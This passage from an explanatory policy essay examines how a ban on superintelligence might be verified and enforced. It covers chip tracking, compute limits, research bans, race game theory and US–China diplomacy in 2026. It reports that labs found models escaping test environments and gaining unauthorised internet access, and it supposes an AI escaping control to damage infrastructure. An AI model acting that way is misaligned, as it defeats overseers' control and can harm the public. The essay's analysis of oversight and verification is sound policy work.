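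An AI chip is typically in use for only a few years, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium remains usable for decades. This difference helps inspectors a little, because if they controlled all new chip production, a secret cluster would gradually wear out and its owner would struggle to replace it.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would follow each one through manufacture, testing and assembly until it reached a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

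A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles set a precedent for tracking new chips. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is technically feasible now for chips. If it failed, governments could halt chip production altogether by closing only a handful of plants.

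Under the draft, owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay privately owned and in their current locations, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them over the internet, as cloud-computing customers already do.

The number of sites to inspect depends heavily on the smallest data centre an agreement would cover. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten quote, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres that drew more than 10 megawatts. The IAEA already covers 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Most of those probably contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Companies have also built many more data centres since the estimate.

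### Checking what the chips are doing

A company can use the same chips to run a permitted model or to train a forbidden one, so inspectors have to distinguish the two uses, not just count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways of doing this.

One of the more promising inspection methods relies on chips in a large training run normally having to exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions exchange much less. Inspectors could allow a group of, for example, 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still run a chatbot, but it would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement through visits and cameras, without reading any code. The limits might also prevent some legitimate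 uses, such as models that process video.

Another method resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. The operator records what each chip has done, and inspectors repeat a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the chip time they have not verified and check whether it would be enough for a forbidden run.

Even a small gap in those accounts matters at a large site. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If inspectors could not account for 1 percent of these, the gap would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which exceeds the draft's limit for a whole training run. Inspectors therefore need continuous monitoring as well as good accounts, as they do at large plutonium plants.

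*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore combines several layers of checks, including network monitoring, sensors, repeated workloads and whistleblower programmes. If no combination of checks is convincing enough, Scher and colleagues' draft would require the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

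### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart's survey, dated November 2024 and posted online in 2025, estimates how long each method would take to develop:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Could start immediately |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite searches | Less than 1 year |
| Keeping track of leading specialists | Less than 1 year |
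| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Less than 2 years |
| A secure processor sealed in with an existing AI chip | 1–2 years, then about a year to make and install |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Packaging or seals that reveal tampering with a chip | 1–5 years |

They conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often do the same job. Relying on inspectors replaces a technical problem with a political one, because a government has to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable sites.

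Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for such visits. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method's trustworthiness depends on how well that key is protected.

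Progress on inspection mechanisms for AI chips has been slow. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no significant advance in more than a year, and they still expected secure versions to take two to five years. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The software may help honest owners find stolen chips, but it can't expose an owner who doesn't use it. Barnett wrote in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that monitoring mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by governments.

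Training is also coming to depend less on having all the chips in one place. Barnett cites research published in 2026, by leading AI companies and by smaller groups, on training a model across separate sites with less communication between them. This makes searching for large buildings and limiting connections less effective. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures might work for a time, but they would extend monitoring to many more people.

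### A training limit that becomes outdated

Compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is, but inspectors can calculate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the time available. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

Take the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at half that speed:

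16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues assumed a less precise number format for their own figures of one week and two years, and an H100 works about twice as fast in that format.

These times shrink as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in a little over four years sixteen H100s will be able to train a model in two weeks that is as capable as one that takes them four years today.

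The amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen like this. Better design can reduce it somewhat, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a limit. At the same rate of decline, the IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, would have dropped to 250 grams in just over four years. Inspectors would then have had to look for amounts small enough to fit in a pocket.

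Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about six, and Barnett reports estimates from three to sixty. The choice makes a large difference to how long a limit would last:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a 10²⁴ FLOP task to need only 10²² |
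|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

The past threefold rate may not continue under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress may have come from growing budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a cap on compute would itself slow progress, and small clusters would benefit less than the averages suggest. But the finding relies partly on extrapolation,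 and it doesn't rule out a new method that works well on few chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that governments can keep lowering the limit. An expert panel could lower it whenever a new model used less compute to match an older one. The European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

A lower limit on training also requires inspectors to find smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years to give the same protection. After that, governments would have to monitor individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden clusters would fail well before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites. Lowering the limit therefore gains time only while inspectors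 can still find the smaller clusters.

### How governments would check a ban on research

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Barnett, who helped write that draft, thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Checking compliance with such a ban would mostly mean keeping track of people. Each country would have an agency that stayed in contact with researchers in related fields, punished violations and gave scientists a secure way to report accidental forbidden discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the researchers' own governments observing, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also monitor where former AI researchers work.

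The inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs could also find signs of prohibited research. These runs would be limited to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done such research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A government would struggle to recruit many of those for a secret project without anyone noticing. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Interviews would probably be more reliable for detecting a large programme than for detecting a few people working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers.

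Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. AI researchers might also accept a ban more readily if they were offered other good jobs.

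The nuclear precedents also relied on physical checks. A scientist who knows how to enrich uranium still needs uranium and a plant, and the work leaves traces that the IAEA can look for under the Additional Protocol. Someone who finds a better training method can send it abroad in a file. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research, which the leading companies are racing to achieve.

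A research ban would also give governments a reason to watch scientists and censor publications. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power much more. Even if they are right, the restrictions would fall on many people whose work posed no danger. The strongest case is for a narrow ban on methods that make hidden training easier, because such methods directly undermine the inspections.

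### Copies, secrets and short warnings

Critics of the nuclear comparison, whose arguments Hatz reviews, point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. The most serious difference for inspectors is that a model's weights can be copied. An accurate inventory can reveal a theft of uranium because the stock gets smaller, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a file, because the original is still there.

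For the same reason, a government can't prove that it has deleted a model. Barnett notes that developers normally save many copies during training, and that nobody has found a way to verify that none remain. South Africa, by contrast, could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium. A leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would have to prevent the training of a forbidden model, because finding it afterwards might be too late.

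Chips also emit no radiation and leave no identifiable traces, so inspectors can't swab a wall to learn what a building once contained. At large sites, they can partly make up for this by measuring heat and electricity use. But heat is weaker evidence than particles of highly enriched uranium, because many industries produce heat and such particles have few innocent explanations.

Inspection is more intrusive for AI because civilians use it everywhere. Data centres hold medical records, bank data and military files, and an AI company's code and weights may be worth billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues would let military and other sensitive sites use more automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners, much as the IAEA keeps routine inspections to agreed points. They would also have inspectors read training code on site without taking data away. Limits on connections reveal even less.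 These compromises would make inspection easier to accept, but a rival would most expect to find a hidden project at the most secret sites.

Even perfect inspections could give very little warning. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about five days, running the chips at half speed. That is similar to the 7 to 10 days the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and closing the factories could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They would keep the chips and factories so that people can go on using existing AI, much as the NPT lets its members keep enrichment plants for nuclear power.

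## 2023 to 2026: whether states and companies would want to hold back

Inspectors can check a data centre only if a government lets them in, and a government will do that only if it prefers a limit on everyone to a race. Most countries that joined the NPT early did not want a bomb, but the countries and companies that lead in AI very much want better AI. Many critics of the nuclear comparison think this difference alone makes it useless.

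### A useful product made by private companies

In June 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA for AI, the London institute Chatham House published a reply, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). Afina and Lewis argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do, while no hard scientific evidence showed that AI threatened human survival. They also thought general-purpose software would be difficult or impossible to contain. They preferred oversight closer to the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medicines, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments.

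*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) sets out the objection in more detail. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, but AI is useful in almost every industry. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas smugglers can move chips, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed. The value of AI also rises gradually, so a slightly better model gives its owner a slight advantage, while even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

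The argument about usefulness is very strong against any plan to control AI as a whole, but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, since people could keep using existing models. However, companies and governments expect much of AI's future value to come from models that such a limit would forbid.

If AI's value grows gradually, restraint could be either easier or harder. A country that stops one step early gives up little, but the next step always looks harmless, and there is no obvious place to stop. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception because it could give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The draft agreements are mainly about superintelligence, so Horowitz and Kahn's criticism applies much better to today's AI than to what the drafts would prohibit.

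The evidence of danger has also changed since 2023. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian translation, mentions reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their advanced models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The essay calls these incidents ambiguous because they did no large-scale harm. They make loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical, but don't show that it would be fatal.

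The same essay stresses that governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private, for-profit companies build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and that other leading developers are in a similar position as they prepare to sell shares to the public. A ban on training larger models would take away much of what their investors are paying for. The NPT, by contrast, let nuclear companies keep selling reactors and fuel under inspection.

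However, competition can also push companies to go faster than they would like. Mahmood writes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, called for slower development in September 2026. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival. A law that slows all of them removes that risk, so a company could sincerely support the law and still race until it passed. But supporting a slower pace is a much smaller commitment than accepting a ban, and a chief executive can safely praise a rule that looks unlikely to be adopted.

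The nuclear comparison can also encourage a race, because people who compare AI with the bomb of 1945, rather than with the treaty of 1968, tend to see a prize for whoever builds it first instead of a danger to contain. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that a commission advising the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later.

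### What major powers have given up before

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager raise a harder objection. They searched arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they want. It banned an entire class of weapon, and the major powers signed it, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable and carried no risk of infecting their own troops. British analysts thought that germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a large nuclear bomb. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

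The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where the superpowers saw little military use for them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences at a time when they worked badly. The United States left that treaty in 2002, once better defences seemed possible.

Smaller countries have given up more, as they did under the NPT, but many of them could rely on a major power for protection. A major power has no stronger country to protect it. It may also see inspection itself as a danger, because inspectors could learn where it is weak.

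The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the closest thing to a counterexample. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, and they scrapped ships to meet the limits. Japan accepted less than its rivals because it could not afford to outbuild them. But the treaty capped only battleships, so the navies put money into cruisers instead, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty shows that major powers can restrain a race in an important weapon for more than a decade. Restraint of that length on AI would fall short of a permanent ban but would still be valuable.

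One good reply from supporters of an AI ban is that superintelligence would endanger its builder too. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves list harm to one's own side among the reasons why biological weapons had limited military use. If governments came to see superintelligence the same way, the biological precedent would support a ban. It would also be a warning, because the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after they were banned.

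The other reply is that less capable AI may be a substitute for superintelligence. Existing models can write software, analyse intelligence and help to discover drugs. If specialised systems could provide most of the military and economic benefits, governments would give up less by forgoing superintelligence. This depends on how much more a superintelligence could do, and people who expect far more from it will be less satisfied with a substitute. Developing better substitutes might also bring a country closer to building the forbidden system.

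The missing precedent is limited evidence that a ban would fail, because very few technologies have been both militarily decisive and impossible to replace. Nuclear weapons are the obvious case, and one failed attempt to abolish them in 1946 doesn't show that every such attempt must fail. But supporters of a ban still have to explain what would be different this time.

### An international monopoly

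Emery-Xu and colleagues think a club modeled on the NPT would be easier to create than verified limits on every country. A few countries would keep the most advanced AI, agree on how to use it, and compensate the rest, perhaps by letting them use the models over the internet. This would suit the leading powers because it would protect their position, but the club's members could still race each other.

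For nuclear weapons, that problem eased. Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough protected weapons to retaliate after any attack, one more warhead was worth little, and they could agree to limit the total. The value of more powerful AI may not level off like this. If a more powerful system is always worth some extra risk, a small club will keep taking risks until something goes wrong.

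Their alternative is a monopoly, a revival of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946. A single international body would control something every country and company needs to build the most powerful AI, most likely the supply of advanced chips. National teams could still write code and analyse data. Inspectors would have to check that nobody else had a large stock of chips, but wouldn't have to study each training run to decide whether it was allowed.

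A monopoly might also discourage rivals by being far ahead. If larger projects keep producing better AI, and the United States, Europe and others pool their resources, a country outside the project might conclude that it could never catch up. A lead in nuclear weapons did not have this effect, because a country with ten bombs is dangerous even if another has a thousand.

The obvious danger is that one government, or a few, could gain control of the body that holds the monopoly and shut the others out. Developing countries would have good reason to fear this. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technical protections, such as training runs that cannot start until several governments have each supplied a digital key. They also mention the cruder method of putting the data centres where any major power could easily bomb them.

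A monopoly would have no close competitor, so it would not be under pressure to cut corners and could stop for years if its tests went badly. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built by an international body would be no safer than one built by a company. A monopoly would therefore still need a rule about what not to build. Falling compute requirements would also weaken it, as they would any other control on chips.

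### Does it help to be ahead?

The United States would have to give up a lead, as it would have under the Baruch Plan. Mahmood estimates that American developers are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China itself produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as America does. Some American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating. They expect China would then accept a deal quickly because it would fear a worse one later.

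History gives this plan mixed support. Japan accepted an unequal deal in 1922 because it could not win the race. But when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb within three years. Mahmood argues that the successful arms control agreements of the Cold War were between countries of roughly equal strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise expect verified limits to be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead, because it is hard to offer the leader anything worth as much as its lead.

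A two-year delay would also be risky if the danger is real, since both countries would spend those years developing more powerful systems. And a government that had worked hard to get two years ahead might no longer want to negotiate.

### A small model of the race

The main reason to expect governments to behave differently this time is the claim that superintelligence would endanger whoever builds it.

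Suppose that a country which builds superintelligence first gains a benefit *V* if all goes well, but suffers a loss *L* if it loses control. If the probability of losing control is *p*, then racing is worth, on average:

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

Let the loss be twenty times as large as the benefit, so that *L* = 20*V*.

- If *p* is 1 percent, racing is worth 0.99*V* − 0.20*V* = **+0.79*V***.
- If *p* is 10 percent, racing is worth 0.90*V* − 2.00*V* = **−1.1*V***.

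The break-even point is *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*), or 1 in 21, which is about 4.8 percent. Two governments with identical values could therefore reach opposite decisions if one thinks the risk is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent.

Experts disagree by at least that much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are guesses about the long run, not measurements of *p*, but they fall on both sides of the break-even point. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the most detailed ban, think the risk with current methods is far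 higher.

The break-even risk also depends on *L*. It falls to about 1 percent if the loss is 100 times the benefit, and rises to almost 17 percent if the loss is only five times the benefit. Governments have accepted some risk of a catastrophic war by keeping nuclear weapons, although some people would say that human extinction is infinitely bad and that no risk of it is worth taking.

So far the model has left out the rival. A government that holds back avoids causing a disaster itself, but it can't avoid one that its rival causes. To include this, suppose that a rival's victory costs the loser *V*, that a disaster costs both countries 20*V* whoever causes it, and that if both race, each is equally likely to win. Racing together is also more dangerous than racing alone, because each side has a reason to skimp on safety. The table shows the average result for one country, in units of *V*:

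| Risk if one races / if both race | It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | +0.79 | 0 | −0.40 | −1.19 |
| 3% / 10% | +0.37 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.57 |
| 10% / 12% | −1.10 | 0 | −2.40 | −2.90 |

In the top row, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both held back than if both raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would therefore need penalties as well as inspections.

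The middle row is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each country most wants to race alone, but would rather give way than have both race. Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that chicken describes AI better than the prisoner's dilemma, because events could get out of control. In such a game, a country has reason to convince its rival that it will never stop, but the result is disastrous if both succeed.

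In the bottom row, each country fears superintelligence and would hold back if it were sure that the other would too, so good inspections might be enough. But each would still race if it expected the other to, because it would still fear being beaten.

The two governments may also hold different beliefs. If Washington believes the top row and Beijing the bottom one, Washington will race. Beijing would then rather race, and average −2.40, than hold back and average −2.90. One optimistic government can therefore lead a frightened one to race. This may be why Scher and colleagues want to be able to threaten a country that goes ahead, instead of relying on the danger to deter it.

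Kluth notes that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can reach a stable arrangement, as the superpowers did through deterrence. Each cooperates because the other can punish a betrayal in the next round. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that such an arrangement may fail for advanced AI, because one successful violation might make the violator too powerful to punish. If so, inspectors would have to detect cheating before it succeeded.

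Companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. If five companies are already racing and the total risk of a disaster that would kill everyone is 10 percent, the managers of a sixth may believe that joining would raise the risk only slightly, while staying out would give up their company's whole share of the profit. That makes voluntary restraint less likely among companies than between two governments. However, governments can forbid companies to race, while no authority can easily do the same to the United States or China.

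The numbers in this model are invented, and real governments don't calculate like this. Leaders also care about prestige, the next election and what their generals tell them. But the model shows why arguments about the size of the risk matter so much politically. A government's estimate of *p* affects both whether it wants an agreement and what kind of enforcement the agreement would need.

### The cloning ban as a precedent for AI

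Campaigners for a pause have cited cloning as evidence that people can decline to develop a technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and a footnote gave human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes as examples. Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, had also listed cloning in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022.

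The restraint on human cloning is evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but we can learn little from it about what happens when there is a lot to gain. Few people wanted a cloned child, and no government expected a military advantage from one. In the model, *V* was close to zero for every state, so it is hardly surprising that states held back.

Inheritable gene editing is a somewhat better precedent, and Grace gives it more weight. Governments have hardly tried it, though a country might hope to make its people healthier or more intelligent than those of its rivals. But the benefit would take at least twenty years to arrive, whereas AI companies can earn money from a new model within weeks. Scientists also don't know how to produce most of the traits a government might want.

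Afina and Lewis suggest, more modestly, that efforts to regulate gene editing and embryo research are worth studying because they dealt with a hard-to-define technology in countries with very different cultures. The cloning negotiations do offer lessons of this kind, particularly about how a dispute over scope can defeat a ban that everyone supports, and these lessons apply whether or not cloning was tempting.

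### Would it take a disaster?

The essay in Minval says that AI has not yet had its Hiroshima, an event that turns fear into political action. Most people have not experienced the dangers that researchers describe, so politicians feel little pressure to create a lasting system of control. The essay adds that waiting for such an event would be too dangerous.

The NPT opened for signature almost 23 years after Hiroshima, so nuclear history doesn't show that a disaster leads quickly to a ban. The bombing also showed every government that the weapon worked, and Stalin began his crash programme to build one that month.

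Later scares did lead to quick agreements, but on narrower measures that left governments' main nuclear programmes alone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The superpowers set up a hotline in June 1963 and agreed in August to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention on warning each other about nuclear accidents.

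Europe's treaty against human cloning came quickly without any disaster, but it cost the governments that signed it almost nothing.

The effect of an AI shock would probably depend on what people thought it showed. If a government used AI to disable a rival's power grid, others might conclude that they needed the same ability, as Stalin did. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and caused the same damage, governments would have more reason to raise their estimate of *p*. A visible accident might also bring the American and Chinese estimates closer together, which private warnings from researchers have not done.

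It would be unwise to rely on a disaster to persuade governments. A small incident might be forgotten within weeks, and one large enough to persuade everyone might be too large to recover from. But governments may be willing to act for only a short time after a shock, and they would use that time better if someone had already worked out the limits and inspections. It is therefore worth drafting agreements that no government would sign today.

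### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No government has joined a treaty limiting how powerful AI may become, and the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. The name of their September talks included "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In American documents from that month onwards, the term therefore means AI in general, not only systems far more capable than humans.

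Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, two experts in a long-running unofficial dialogue published proposals for both governments. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-assisted cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without that definition, the two countries could use the same words for very different degrees of automation.

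These proposals cover the military use of AI but not its development. They are also close to what the two governments have already accepted. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has endorsed the new proposals.

At the summit, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese statement said the countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

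Lonergan argues that this is not arms control, because it doesn't restrain either country's AI or include any way to verify or enforce a promise. She compares it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis, and the habit of sharing information might make a later agreement easier. The channel could also let both governments say they were dealing with the danger while they continued to race.

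The United States and China show little sign of wanting to stop. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". After his summit with Xi, he rejected the idea of slowing down and said he wanted to keep the American lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, which gives them a reason to fear uncontrollable AI even if they doubt that it could kill everyone.

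On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also promise to make sure their models don't hack into computer systems in unintended ways.

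The accord sets no limit on what the companies may build. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose who checks its work and how. Mahmood objects that it does not legally compel companies to act and that it leaves out autonomous weapons. Outside audits could still give governments information they would need for a binding agreement. But the accord does little about the incentive to race, because a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty and might gain on its rivals.

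Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. If the United States and China, both G20 members, accepted independent checks, they would go further than they did in September, when they promised each other only information.
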